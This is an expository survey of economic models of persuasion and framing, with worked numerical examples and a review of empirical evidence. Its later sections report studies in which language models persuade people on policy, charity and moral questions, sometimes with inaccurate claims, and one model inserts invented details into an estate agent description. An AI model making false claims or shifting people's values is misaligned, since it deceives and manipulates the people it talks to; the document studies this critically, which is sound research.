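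This doctor can communicate by recommendation alone, but that is not always possible. When utility depends on the posterior, a listener might accept an option when she is unsure of the state but refuse it when she is nearly sure, whichever state it is. If the adviser merged the two messages that lead her to refuse into one recommendation to refuse, she would become unsure and accept. The fund customer does the opposite. With matched pitches, she buys when she is nearly sure of either state and refuses when she is unsure. Lipnowski and Mathevet show that recommendations still suffice if the listener dislikes information for its own sake and the adviser is benevolent, but they warn that this may not hold if the adviser's and listener's interests conflict.

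Liu's *Bayesian Risk Preference Persuasion* (2026) applies the same posterior-based method to attitudes towards risk. The receiver starts with a rule for evaluating uncertain losses and revises it when she learns the state of the system. The revision must be consistent with her original evaluation. The sender's signal affects this revision through the receiver's beliefs about the state, so he again chooses among distributions of posteriors. In Liu's main application, the sender is a reinsurer who designs information about the risks an insurer wants to share.

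Utilities of this kind are hard to measure. Two patients might be alike except that one has an extra term in her utility equal to 5 times her probability of being ill, perhaps because she finds a diagnosis validating. Her probability of illness after any test equals her prior on average, so the extra term adds the same amount to the value of every test, and both patients choose the same one. Salonia (2025), in *Identifying Belief-dependent Preferences*, argues that earlier theories offer no observable data to separate people's tastes for outcomes from their tastes for beliefs. Salonia proposes using choices between plans that determine both what a person will learn and what she can do afterwards. Those choices can reveal whether she expects to distort the news, and the distortions reveal which beliefs she prefers to hold.

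## Published models in which a sender chooses the frame

In the fund and judge examples, a frame changed the receiver's utilities directly. In most published models of information design, the sender's choice of words can change which possibilities the receiver distinguishes, how likely she thinks they are or how she interprets evidence, but not how much she values a fully described outcome. Economists who study contracts let frames change what a product is worth to a buyer, but the sellers in their models don't design evidence.

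### Splitting a state in two

Evsyukova, Innocenti and Lomys (2024), in *Information Design with Frame Choice*, study a receiver who treats two different states as one. The sender can leave her with this coarse frame, or explain the difference and give her a fine frame. He then chooses a signal, as in Bayesian persuasion.

Their example is a borrower choosing between a fixed-rate and a floating-rate loan. Her adviser gets 1 if she takes the floating-rate loan and 0 otherwise. The fixed-rate loan is always worth 0 to her, and the value of the floating-rate loan depends on interest rates:

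| | Rates stay low | Rates rise mildly | Rates rise sharply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.05 |
| Value of the floating-rate loan | 1 | −1 | −10 |

Under the fine frame, the adviser faces the same kind of problem as the prosecutor. He recommends the floating-rate loan whenever rates will stay low and in 6/13 of cases where they will rise mildly, but never before a sharp rise. Out of 100 borrowers, 30 get the recommendation when it is right and 30 when it is wrong, so borrowers who get it are only just willing to follow it. The borrower therefore takes the floating-rate loan with probability 3/5.

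Under the coarse frame, she thinks only of "low" and "high" rates. A number λ between 0 and 1 describes how she pictures high rates, with weight λ on a mild rise and 1 − λ on a sharp one:

probability of high rates = λ × 0.65 + (1 − λ) × 0.05

value of the floating-rate loan if rates are high = λ × (−1) + (1 − λ) × (−10)

She applies the same weights to the adviser's signal when working out how often he recommends the floating-rate loan before rates rise. The true probability of a rise is 0.70, so she always underestimates it. Evsyukova and colleagues base this on Ahn and Ergin's partition-dependent expected utility.

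If λ is 1, the borrower pictures only a mild rise. What the adviser recommends before a sharp rise doesn't affect how she interprets his advice, so he can recommend the floating-rate loan before every sharp rise. He also recommends it before 7/13 of mild rises. She takes it with probability 0.30 + 0.35 + 0.05 = 7/10.

If λ is 3/4, she gives high rates a probability of only 0.5, but thinks a floating-rate loan would be worth −3.25 if they occurred. The low value outweighs the low probability. The adviser can recommend the loan in only 16/39 of the mild rises and in none of the sharp ones, so she takes it with probability 17/30. Since this is less than 3/5, he prefers to explain the difference between the two kinds of rise.

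### Why an explanation can hurt the borrower

Evsyukova and colleagues judge the borrower's welfare by two criteria. The objective criterion uses the fine frame's probabilities and values, whichever frame she has. The subjective criterion uses the probabilities and values of the frame she has at the time. Their numbers imply these expected values:

| How the borrower pictures higher rates | Probability of the floating-rate loan | Objective welfare | Subjective welfare |
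|---|---|---|---|
| Mild and sharp rises separately (fine frame) | 3/5 | 0 | 0 |
| Only a mild rise (λ = 1) | 7/10 | −0.55 | 0 |
| Mostly a mild rise (λ = 3/4) | 17/30 | 0.03 | 0 |
| Only a sharp rise (λ = 0) | 1 | −0.85 | 0.45 |

By the objective criterion, an explanation helps the borrower who pictures only a mild rise but hurts the borrower with λ = 3/4. Her excessive fear of high rates had limited how often the adviser could mislead her. Once she learns that a mild rise would cost her only 1, he can wrongly recommend the floating-rate loan so often that his advice is worth nothing to her.

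Even learning about a hidden benefit can hurt the buyer. Suppose a product is worth 1 with probability 0.3, −1 with probability 0.6 and 2 with probability 0.1, and the buyer overlooks the last possibility by lumping it with the bad one. The seller recommends the product whenever it is worth 1 or 2, and in 2/3 of the cases where it is worth −1, so the buyer's expected gain is 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.4 = 0.1. If the seller tells her about the overlooked benefit, he can recommend the product in 5/6 of the bad cases, and her expected gain falls to 0.

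The subjective criterion gives a different reason to avoid explanations. Evsyukova and colleagues conclude that "ignorance is bliss" from the borrower's point of view. A borrower who pictures only a sharp rise thinks it has a probability of 0.05, so she takes the floating-rate loan without advice and expects to gain 0.95 − 0.5 = 0.45. After an explanation, she would refuse the loan unless persuaded further, and the adviser's best signal would leave her with an expected gain of 0.

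But her expected gain of 0.45 is a poor measure of her interests, because it is calculated from a 5 percent chance of higher rates when the true chance is 70 percent. By the objective criterion, the explanation raises her welfare from −0.85 to 0. The objective result for λ = 3/4 is therefore the better argument against compulsory explanations. To act on that result, a regulator would need to know how borrowers imagine the states they group together.

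The utilities of detailed outcomes do not change with the frame, although Evsyukova and colleagues describe the borrower's preferences as depending on it. In the appendix, a floating-rate loan under "high rates" is a lottery between the outcomes of a mild and a sharp rise, and each outcome has the same utility in both frames. The explanation changes which possibilities the borrower distinguishes and how likely she thinks they are, without making her care more about losing money.

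### Changing only the prior

Dütting and colleagues assume that a slogan changes only the receiver's prior. They defend this assumption by citing framing experiments, including one by Tore Ellingsen and others, which suggest that framing affects beliefs rather than preferences.

They argue that a frame that varies with the state is just a signal, and they give a second reason for excluding such frames. A sender might plan to use the colour red when people are full, but red may make them hungry whatever he intends it to mean. However, this example fits their model badly, because hunger makes food more valuable to a diner, which looks more like a change in her utility than in her prior.

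Their main results concern how hard it is to find the best frame. If the signal is already fixed, a tiny change in the receiver's prior can have a large effect. Suppose a defendant is guilty with probability 0.33, and the prosecutor's investigation implicates all guilty defendants and half of the innocent ones. (The published example gives different probabilities for the signal, but these are the ones that produce its results.) After an implicating message, the judge's probability of guilt is:

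0.33 ÷ (0.33 + 0.335) = 0.496

The judge acquits everyone because her posterior probability of guilt is below the 0.5 she needs to convict. If the prosecutor's style of argument raises her prior to 1/3, her posterior reaches 0.5, and she convicts everyone the investigation implicates, or about 66 percent of defendants.

The jump disappears if the prosecutor can redesign the investigation. He can implicate a share p ÷ (1 − p) of the innocent when the judge's prior is p. The conviction rate is 66.0 percent when her prior is 0.33 and 66.5 percent when it is 1/3. A sender who slightly misjudges the effect of his slogan therefore loses little if he adjusts the signal to leave a small margin for error.

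Choosing the frame and signal together is computationally easier than choosing the frame for a fixed signal. With a fixed signal, finding even an approximately best prior is NP-hard, which means that no known method can solve every large case in a reasonable time. This is true even if the sender can induce any prior. For the joint problem, Dütting and colleagues give an approximation method whose running time grows faster than a polynomial but more slowly than an exponential, provided that the receiver will follow recommendations very slightly against her interests. If the sender can induce any prior and cares only about the receiver's action, there is a fast exact method. Their paper leaves open how hard the joint problem is in general.

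Hardness results like these concern worst cases, so they offer consumers little protection. A company with twenty possible slogans can evaluate each one. In *When and Why is Persuasion Hard?*, Wojtowicz (2024) also uses computational complexity to study why persuasive messages are hard for people to produce.

### Searching for slogans with language models

Dütting and colleagues tested their approach with large language models. They invented an outdoor clothing brand, Himalaya, that wants to attract customers who care mainly about looking good. The state is whether a product is chic or functional, and whether it is durable. The slogan and product description are the frame, and discounts are the signal.

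The procedure has four steps:

1. A language model writes a slogan and description.
2. A language model estimates what a typical target customer would believe after reading them, and a model also scores how accurate the text is.
3. A conventional program calculates the best discount policy for those beliefs and the profit it would bring.
4. The first model receives the results and tries again.

To check the estimates of customers' beliefs, Dütting and colleagues showed 55 people a real description of Patagonia's clothing, without the brand name. Participants compared the four product types in pairs and said which was more likely to describe the brand's products. The researchers converted these answers into probabilities. GPT-5.2's estimates were very close to the human average. Claude Sonnet 4 ranked the four types in the same order but gave less similar probabilities. Both models then searched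 for better text and found versions that scored higher than Patagonia's for this audience.

That result is weaker than it may seem because the 55 people judged only the starting text, while GPT-5.2 estimated how customers would respond to the new versions. Participants also answered from the viewpoint of an imagined customer, and nobody bought anything. Most importantly for preference change, the researchers fixed the customers' utilities in advance and measured only beliefs, so they could not have told whether a slogan made people care more about durability.

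*Non-Bayesian Information Design* (Lin, 2026) describes a related study in which a language model wrote a description of an estate agent for a buyer who loved the outdoors. The model added sentences tailored to the buyer that were not in the agent's profile, and if such additions are false, they are lies rather than frames.

### Risk attitudes that depend on beliefs

In Liu's model, a receiver's attitude to risk can change, but only in a way that follows from her beliefs. The receiver might originally use the average of the worst half of the possible outcomes, which is a case of average value-at-risk. Liu requires time consistency, which means that the receiver's revised evaluations must agree with her original one when combined using suitable weights.

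For example, suppose an insurer faces either a calm or a stormy season. A calm season brings a loss of 0 or 2, and a stormy one a loss of 6 or 10, with equal chances in each case. If the two seasons are equally likely, the worst half of the outcomes are those of the stormy season, which average 8. Liu's rule then gives the stormy season a weight of 2 and the calm season a weight of 0:

0.5 × 2 × 8 + 0.5 × 0 × 2 = 8

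These weights determine how cautious she is once she learns which season it will be:

| Initial probability of storms | How she evaluates a stormy season | How she evaluates a calm season |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | Average of all outcomes | Average of the worst third |
| 0.50 | Average of all outcomes | Worst outcome |
| 0.75 | Average of the worst two-thirds | Worst outcome |

The receiver can become less cautious after learning that storms are coming because her original evaluation already allowed for them. A sender who changes her beliefs about the season also changes how cautious she will be later. But two messages that leave her with the same beliefs lead to the same revision, so belief sufficiency holds and Bayes plausibility limits what the sender can do. The model does not cover a speech that makes her more reckless without changing her beliefs about storms.

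### Changing worldviews and interpretations

Other models depart from Bayesian persuasion without changing utilities. In Galperti's *Persuasion* (2019), the receiver's worldview may assign some states zero probability, so she needs a new prior if she sees evidence she had thought impossible. Galperti works out when a sender should present such evidence, and when he should hide it and take advantage of her existing worldview. For example, a judge who believed that police officers never lie might convict because of that belief, and a prosecutor would then have no reason to challenge it.

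In *Using Models to Persuade*, Schwartzstein and Sunderam (2019) study senders who offer an interpretation of data that the receiver already has. An interpretation, which they call a model, specifies how likely the data would be in each state. The receiver adopts the interpretation that makes the data most likely given her prior.

For a judge with a prior of 0.3, the posterior is:

probability of guilt = 0.3 × (probability of the data if he is guilty) ÷ fit

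Since the probability of the data cannot exceed 1, her posterior probability of guilt cannot exceed 0.3 ÷ fit. If her own interpretation has a fit of 0.8, the prosecutor's must fit at least as well, so he can raise her posterior to no more than 0.375, which is too low to convict.

But suppose the evidence is messy and the correct interpretation has a fit of only 0.1. The prosecutor can claim that a guilty person would certainly leave this evidence and an innocent person never would. That interpretation has a higher fit, 0.3, so the judge adopts it and becomes certain of guilt. People who know the true model can be the easiest to mislead when that model fits the data badly, as Schwartzstein and Sunderam point out.

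Competition does not necessarily lead the judge to the truth. A defence lawyer could reply that anyone, guilty or innocent, would have left the same evidence. This interpretation has a perfect fit of 1 and returns the judge to her prior of 0.3. Schwartzstein and Sunderam find that competition tends to neutralise data in this way, because interpretations that fit very well do not move beliefs much. That protects the judge from the prosecutor's story, but it may also lead her to ignore useful evidence.

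In an online appendix, Schwartzstein and Sunderam divide the effect of persuasion on the receiver into two parts. The information component is what she would gain by replacing her default interpretation with the true one. The framing component is the further effect of adopting the sender's interpretation instead of the true one. Persuasion can therefore leave her worse off overall even when the information component is positive.

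In *Tailored Stories*, Aina considers a sender who must offer interpretations without knowing what the receiver will see. A fund manager might tell clients in advance that a good year would show his skill and a bad year would show only that markets were difficult. The clients adopt whichever explanation best fits the result, so he can benefit from offering both.

### Carrying an association into the wrong setting

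A 2008 model by Sendhil Mullainathan, Joshua Schwartzstein and Andrei Shleifer explains persuasion through coarse thinking, in which people group different situations into broad categories. Evsyukova and colleagues describe the receiver in this model as knowing all the possible states but not properly distinguishing the situations in which information arises. For example, a shopper who has learned to trust people in white coats at a clinic might also trust an actor in a white coat selling toothpaste.

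The sender does not commit to a signal and only partly controls the information. The receiver chooses the category that fits what she sees, and the sender anticipates and exploits her choice. She misjudges what the message implies, not how much she values clean teeth. A right to return the toothpaste would help only if she learned from using it that it was no better than other brands. A competitor might correct her mistake, but he could also run the same kind of ad, with an actor in a white coat.

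### A sales pitch that wears off

*Contracts with Framing* (Salant and Siegel, 2018) models frames that temporarily change how much buyers value products. Buyers can cancel after the effect wears off, much as European consumers can return many online purchases within 14 days.

Suppose a seller knows that a lamp is worth $100 to a customer. A sales pitch that briefly makes it seem worth $130 does not let him charge more than $100, because at any higher price she would return the lamp once she got home. More generally, framing does not increase profit when the buyer has no private information, according to an abstract for a talk on the paper at Caltech's Bray Theory Workshop.

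Framing can help a seller who cannot tell his customers apart. Suppose he sells basic and premium versions of a product, production costs nothing, and a pitch raises only the apparent value of the premium version to keen buyers:

| | Basic version | Premium version |
|---|---|---|
| Value to a casual buyer | $40 | $50 |
| Value to a keen buyer | $70 | $120 |
| Value to a keen buyer during the pitch | $70 | $150 |

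Without the pitch, the seller charges $40 for the basic version. A keen buyer would gain $30 by buying it, so he can charge her at most $90 for the premium version. With the pitch, he can charge her $120, because both versions then seem to offer her a gain of $30 and she is willing to take the premium one. At home, the premium version is worth exactly the $120 she paid, so she has no reason to return it.

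The right to cancel prevents her from paying more than the product is worth to her, but it does not recover the $30 she would have gained without the pitch. She can return the premium version for a refund, but she does not get another chance to buy the basic one. The right also helps only if the pitch wears off, because a buyer whose tastes had changed permanently would not want to cancel.

Salant and Siegel find that framing can increase total welfare, the combined gains of buyers and sellers, when few buyers have a low willingness to pay. This can happen in the example if there are nine keen buyers and one casual buyer. Without a pitch, the seller earns $850 if he offers both versions but $1,080 if he sells only the premium version at $120, so he drops the basic version. With the pitch, he offers both and earns $1,120. The casual buyer now pays $40 for a product worth $40 to him, so the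 seller takes the whole gain. In regulated markets where buyers are alike, Salant and Siegel find that framing reduces total welfare if it is not too strong.

### Decoys that nobody buys

A seller may be able to do better by changing the frame during the sale. *Screening with Frames* (Ostrizek and Shishkin, 2022) models a seller who designs a series of choices and picks a frame for each stage. When buyers are sophisticated, meaning that they correctly predict how later frames will affect them, the seller needs only three stages. The frame makes the products look more valuable in the first stage, less valuable in the second, and more valuable again in the third. The seller also includes decoy contracts that nobody chooses.

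The decoys keep keen buyers away from cheap products. Suppose anyone who asks for the $40 basic version will later hear a pitch for a $165 deluxe version. A keen buyer values the deluxe version at $200 during the pitch but only $130 when she is calm. During the pitch, she would choose it over the basic version, because its apparent gain of $35 exceeds the $30 she would gain from the basic one. Just before the pitch, while still calm, she would foresee this and leave rather than end up with the deluxe version. Asking for the basic version would therefore get her nothing, so she buys the premium version for $120 instead. A casual buyer who would never pay $165 can safely buy the basic one.

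A sophisticated buyer loses money here even though she correctly predicts what she will do. A right to cancel would let her return the deluxe version for a refund but not switch to the basic version. To switch, she would need the right to exchange her purchase for anything else on the list. Naive buyers, who do not foresee the effects of later frames, do worse. Ostrizek and Shishkin show that a seller facing both kinds of buyer can separate them and take all the naive buyers' gains from trade.

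The seller in their main application is a monopolist. In this example, a competitor who sold the basic version without further pitches would defeat the seller's strategy, as long as keen buyers could find and recognise the competitor's offer.

### Competition that adds confusion

Competition may fail to help buyers if sellers can make their offers hard to compare. In *Price Competition with Consumer Confusion*, Chioveanu and Zhou (2009) model firms that sell identical products. Each firm chooses a price and a price frame, which is a way of presenting the price. For example, one shop might give a price per kilogram while another advertises a discount on a pack of three.

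Different or complicated frames confuse some buyers, so a firm can charge more and still keep customers. If buyers could compare all offers, the cheapest firm would win every sale, and competition would drive prices down to cost. In Chioveanu and Zhou's symmetric equilibrium, prices and frames both vary, and all firms make positive profits. Adding firms can raise the industry's total profits and harm consumers.

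The products are identical, so a buyer who overpays may be happy with what she bought. A right to return it helps her only if she later discovers that another shop was cheaper. Requiring every shop to show prices in the same simple format would address the confusion more directly.

Cancellation rights can also make sellers' advice more credible, because a seller who must take back unsuitable products on good terms has less reason to recommend them. *Sales Talk, Cancellation Terms, and the Role of Consumer Protection* (Inderst and Ottaviani, 2009) studies sellers who advise customers on whether a product suits them. Even when all buyers are wary of the seller's motives, they buy too often and return too much. Inderst and Ottaviani find that a legal minimum standard for cancellation terms can make consumers better off.

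## Evidence on whether persuasive messages work through beliefs

Whether real messages change only beliefs is an empirical question. *Persuasion: Empirical Evidence* (DellaVigna and Gentzkow, 2010) reviews studies of consumers, voters, donors and investors, and divides explanations of persuasion into two groups. In belief-based models, a message changes what people do by changing what they think is true. People in these models may be Bayesians, or they may make mistakes such as counting repeated information twice or overlooking the sender's motives. In preference-based models, a message changes what people do independently of their beliefs.

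DellaVigna and Gentzkow acknowledge that they use the term "preference-based" loosely, because their preference-based models include Becker and Murphy's theory, in which advertisements are goods and tastes stay fixed. Evidence against belief-based models is therefore not enough to show that a message changed anyone's utilities.

### What a study has to measure

Most field studies measure only how much behaviour changed. To compare them, DellaVigna and Gentzkow calculate a persuasion rate, which is the share of people who changed their behaviour among those who got the message and were not already doing what the sender wanted:

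persuasion rate = difference in behaviour ÷ (difference in exposure × share not already persuaded)

Suppose a campaign raises turnout by 1 percentage point, but its letters reach only 10 percent of voters and 80 percent would have voted anyway. The persuasion rate is 0.01 ÷ (0.1 × 0.2), or 50 percent. This is an impressive figure, but it gives no clue to why the letters worked. Since choices alone cannot separate beliefs from utilities, researchers need a situation in which the two groups of models make different predictions:

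| Situation | Belief-based models | Preference-based models |
|---|---|---|
| The receiver already knows a lot | The message has less effect | The message may work as well as ever |
| The message contains no information | No effect | An effect is possible |
| The sender's bias is well known | Bayesian receivers discount the message | Receivers need not discount it |
| The receiver can avoid the message | No reason to avoid it, except to save time | She may go to some trouble to avoid it |

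Several results that DellaVigna and Gentzkow review fit belief-based models. Among households that had never bought a new yogurt, one extra television advertisement a week had the same effect as a 10-cent price cut. The effect on households that had already bought it was a fifth as large and not statistically distinguishable from zero. We would expect this difference if people learn about the yogurt from advertisements, although those who had tried it may also have had more settled tastes.

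Newspaper endorsements are better evidence that persuasive messages work through beliefs. In the 2000 presidential election, a Denver newspaper's surprising endorsement of the Democratic candidate had a persuasion rate of 6.5 percent, compared with 2 percent for a predictable one in the *New York Times*. It is hard to see why surprise would matter if endorsements worked by changing what readers care about.

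Messages can also work through beliefs when receivers are not good Bayesians. Stock analysts tend to praise companies that do business with their employers. Large investors ignored "buy" recommendations from these analysts, while small investors took them at face value.

The clearest evidence for preference-based models comes from people who avoided a message. In an experiment on door-to-door fundraising, households that received a notice the day before the visit were 10 to 25 percent less likely to be at home, and giving fell by 30 percent when the notice included a "do not disturb" box. DellaVigna and Gentzkow attribute the result to social pressure. But social pressure is an incentive, because it makes refusing unpleasant, so the households may have cared about the charity as much as before.

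### A photograph on a loan offer

Marianne Bertrand and her co-authors tested messages with no obvious information in them. In their experiment, which DellaVigna and Gentzkow describe, a South African lender sent letters to 53,194 former clients and randomly varied the interest rate and the design. When the letter included a photograph of a woman, 9.1 percent of clients applied for a loan within a month, compared with 8.5 percent when it had no photograph. Cutting the monthly interest rate from 6.5 to 4.5 percent raised applications by the same amount. Showing one example loan instead of several had an effect of about the same size, and so did leaving out suggestions for using the money.

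The photograph raised applications by only 0.6 percentage points, although the comparison with interest rates makes its effect look large. The design features were only marginally significant when taken together, and no theory of advertising explains which ones mattered, so some of the individual effects may be due to chance.

Two belief-based explanations also remain possible. Clients may have inferred from the design that the lender was friendly or its terms simple. Or the photograph may have stopped them from throwing the letter away, so more of them learned the interest rate. The lender could have tested the second explanation by telephoning some clients with the terms before the letter arrived. If the photograph worked by getting people to read the offer, it should have made little difference to clients who already knew the terms.

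It is hard to be sure that a message gives its recipients no new information. In November 1997, the *New York Times* reported on page A28 that a drug patented by the company EntreMed might cure a type of cancer, and the company's shares rose by 28 percent. Five months later, the newspaper put an almost identical article on its front page, and the shares rose by 330 percent in a day. The second article added no facts, but many investors were probably reading about the drug for the first time.

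### Naming a game

Laboratory experiments can control beliefs more tightly. In *Social framing effects*, Ellingsen, Johannesson and colleagues (2012) had people play a prisoner's dilemma, a two-player game in which each player does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Players cooperated more often when the experimenters called it the "Community Game" than the "Stock Market Game".

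The name could have made people want to cooperate, or it could have made them expect cooperation from the other player. Suppose that each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if neither does. If only one cooperates, that player gets 0 and the other gets 4. A player who dislikes taking advantage of people might value that 4 at only 2. If she thinks the other player will cooperate with probability q, her expected utilities are:

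- from cooperating, 3q
- from defecting, 2q + (1 − q) = 1 + q

She cooperates when q is at least 0.5, so a name that raises q from 0.4 to 0.6 changes her choice without changing her utilities. If she moves second, she already knows what the other player did, so she should cooperate after cooperation and defect after defection, whatever the game is called. Bernold (2023) reasons similarly in *Accounting for preferences and beliefs in social framing effects*. A frame could change beliefs only when the players moved at the same time, but a change in social preferences should have affected both versions.

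Ellingsen and colleagues found that the effect of the name vanished when players moved in turn or when only one of the two players controlled her own action. They conclude that names like "Community" help people coordinate by changing what they expect of each other, not by triggering a desire to cooperate.

*Social Framing Effects in Leadership* (2020) supports this conclusion. In a repeated game, players contributed more when the game was called "Wall Street" than when it was called "Community", the opposite of what one would expect if the word "community" made people kinder. The difference disappeared once the researchers controlled for players' beliefs about each other. This is weaker evidence than the result of changing the game's rules, because people who want to contribute may also expect others to, so controlling for beliefs could hide a change in preferences. Bernold's experiments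 with public goods games measured social preferences separately and produced mixed results on framing, although preferences and beliefs both predicted who cooperated.

Ellingsen's experiment gives only weak support to Dütting and colleagues' model of slogans, because the belief that changed was about how another player would respond to the same name. Advertising slogans and sermons often concern choices where nobody else's action matters. In the version of the experiment closest to that situation, the name had no detectable effect.

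### News frames and a discarded phrase

Political scientists have long suspected that news stories change how much a belief counts, not what people believe. Nelson, Oxley and Clawson (1997), in *Toward a Psychology of Framing Effects*, distinguish framing from traditional persuasion on these grounds. A reader might think that a welfare programme helps poor families, which is worth +4 to her, and that it costs too much, which is worth −6. Her opinion of the programme is the weighted sum, on invented weights:

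| | Weight on helping families | Weight on cost | Opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| After a story about families | 0.7 | 0.3 | 2.8 − 1.8 = +1 |
| After a story about taxes | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.6 − 3.6 = −2 |

To test this account, researchers have to measure both what people believe and how important they consider each belief. One later experiment did so with 1,537 participants and found that a news frame worked through both. Even a change in importance could be explained by a change in belief, because a reader who sees a newspaper devote a whole page to the cost of welfare may infer that the cost is a serious problem. Dütting and colleagues cite related work by Nelson and Oxley as evidence that frames influence beliefs, so the same line of research can be used to support either view.

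Milena Djourelova's *Persuasion through Slanted Language* (2023) studies a change of wording outside the laboratory. In 2013 the Associated Press, a news agency that supplies articles to many local outlets, stopped using the phrase "illegal immigrant". Djourelova compared outlets that relied on the agency to different degrees and found that people more exposed to the change became less supportive of restrictive immigration policies. The new wording may have led them to give less weight to lawbreaking. It may also have changed their beliefs about how many immigrants had broken the law, or about what respectable journalists think. Asking readers to estimate the number of immigrants without legal status would help separate these explanations.

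### Conversations full of facts

Researchers can vary an AI persuader's strategy at random and count every claim in a conversation. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) did this with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked with one of 19 language models for about nine minutes on average, and then rated their agreement again. The statements covered a politically balanced set of 707 issues. The researchers told each model which position to argue for and which of eight strategies to use.

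Instructing the language model to provide facts and evidence worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 points for a prompt that only asked it to be as persuasive as it could. Moral reframing, in which the persuader connects an issue to the listener's own values, was less persuasive than the simple prompt. Across the strategies, each additional fact-checkable claim was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion. Tailoring the conversation to the listener's background and opinions added less than half a point on average.

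Human experts have not done better by other means. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, a preprint from June 2026 that the team has since revised, compared AI systems with people who had prepared for the task and could win up to £1,000. The effects on opinions were as follows:

| Human persuaders | Effect of the humans, in points | Lead of the AI systems, in points |
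|---|---|---|
| 132 online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 online workers who did well in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The online workers in the first row had no advance preparation and could win only £10.

The AI systems lost their lead over the coached debaters when the researchers limited the AI's messages to human length and speed. The limits cut the AI's factual claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Participants thought the arguments were weaker and felt they had learned less. These ratings fell by almost twice as much as ratings of how well the AI had understood them. Human persuaders who said they relied mainly on stories, questions or their partner's values were no more persuasive than those who relied on facts.

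These results fit a belief-based account, but the experiments never varied the number of claims on its own, and the limits also made the messages shorter and slower. A factual claim can also change a listener's decision weights without telling her anything new. If an AI system mentions the price of rail tickets, a listener who already knows it may start to consider cost for the first time that day. Hackenburg and colleagues note that a longer list of claims may work because it is more likely to include the argument a particular listener finds most appealing. That argument could appeal to her because of what she values.

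### When false claims work too

False claims can change beliefs too, but Bayesian persuasion models do not allow for them. In the 2025 experiments, 81 percent of the claims were rated accurate in fact-checking, but the most persuasive conditions tended to produce less accurate claims. When one version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other prompts.

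False claims do not seem to have been more persuasive than true ones. Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make up information and found no gain in persuasion, but this was a weak test because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. In the 2026 experiments, accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same association with persuasion. Participants also had little idea when they were hearing falsehoods. The share of inaccurate claims correlated at only 0.05 with their sense that their partner had lied or made things up.

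A rational listener can believe a false claim if she has no way to check it, so equal responses to true and false claims do not prove that she reasoned badly. But she should allow for how the speaker chooses claims. Suppose an AI system will make 20 favourable claims about a policy whether or not the policy is any good. A listener who knows this learns nothing from the number of claims. If she instead treats each claim as separate evidence that is 1.1 times as likely when the policy is good, 20 claims multiply her odds by 1.1²⁰, or about 6.7, and raise her probability that the policy is good from 0.3 to 0.74. Ten claims would raise it only to 0.53.

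In this example, the listener's utilities stay fixed, and hearing more claims persuades her more, whether or not they are true. DellaVigna and Gentzkow would count this as belief-based persuasion, since she neglects the sender's motives. Her belief still moves in a predictable direction, which violates Bayes plausibility. The experiments fit this description better than they fit either Bayesian updating or a change in values. They do not establish it, because the researchers measured participants' agreement with policies, not how likely they thought particular facts were.

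### Giving money away

Charitable giving is harder to explain by beliefs alone, since a donor has to care about the people she helps. In their last experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues gave participants a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. Compared with a control group, people who had talked with Claude Opus 4.6 gave 21.3 pence more, and those who had talked with canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity gave 6.6 pence more.

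The researchers had told the AI system to explain what donations achieve, using concrete facts. It could therefore have succeeded by convincing people that their money would do more good. But participants also rated it higher than the canvassers on all seven ways it might have led them to give. The differences were largest for helping them plan how to give and for leading them from small commitments to larger ones, neither of which requires a new belief about the charity. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that these ratings may only reflect a general feeling of having been convinced.

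Opinions also don't reliably predict behaviour. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier work in which effects on attitudes and behaviour could be unrelated, and in which information-dense conversations did less to move people to political action.

### Moral judgments and value priorities

Few of these results concern values, but two recent experiments measured something closer to them. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 young adults in Hong Kong to rate situations, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly, on a scale from 1 to 9, where 9 meant extremely immoral. A chatbot then argued for leniency if the rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5. In other conversations, a second chatbot talked about non-moral matters.

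When the chatbot argued for strictness, the average rating rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and was 4.7 two weeks later. When it argued for leniency, the average fell from 7.5 to 7.0 and then to 6.8. Teng and colleagues describe the effects as growing over time, but the changes between the second and third ratings were not statistically significant. The chatbot's effects on how much punishment people recommended were inconsistent.

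The chatbot always argued towards the middle of the scale, which is a problem because extreme ratings tend to be less extreme the second time, even without any persuasion. The control condition could not be used to measure the size of this drift, because its average rating was already between 5 and 6. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out this explanation, but an experiment that chose the direction of argument at random would be more convincing.

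Even a genuine change in these ratings may not reflect a change in values. The chatbot might have persuaded someone that family members are easier to trust in a small firm, or that passing over better candidates does more damage than she had realised. She would then judge the manager differently while holding the same moral standards. To detect a change in standards, the researchers would have needed to ask about cases the conversation had not covered.

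Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) measured general values directly in *Deflecting the Value Compass*. In a preregistered experiment, 200 American adults gave advice on three real dilemmas and completed a values questionnaire after each one. For the second dilemma, some first talked with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes. The researchers told the systems to help people think without naming values or recommending a decision. A control group read fixed considerations that the same systems had generated.

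After the conversations, participants gave more priority to personal concerns, relative to social ones, than the control group did. The difference was 0.31 to 0.43 points on the questionnaire's scale. It arose mainly because participants attached more importance to self-enhancement values, which cover achievement and power. The difference had almost disappeared by the third dilemma, which participants considered without AI.

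Facts about someone else's dilemma probably would not justify caring more about achievement in general. A temporary change in decision weights is more plausible, perhaps because the conversation brought personal ambitions to mind. A belief-based explanation is still possible, since people who found themselves writing about careers might have concluded that they cared about success more than they had thought. The systems had no instructions to change anyone's values, so the result does not show how much a sender with that aim could change them.

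### How long the effects last

The experiments followed people for very different periods:

| Outcome | Immediate effect | Later effect |
|---|---|---|
| Policy opinions, 2025 experiments | Set at 100% | 36–42% of it remained after a month |
| Policy opinions, AI persuaders, 2026 | 12.9 points | 1.9 points after 5–10 months |
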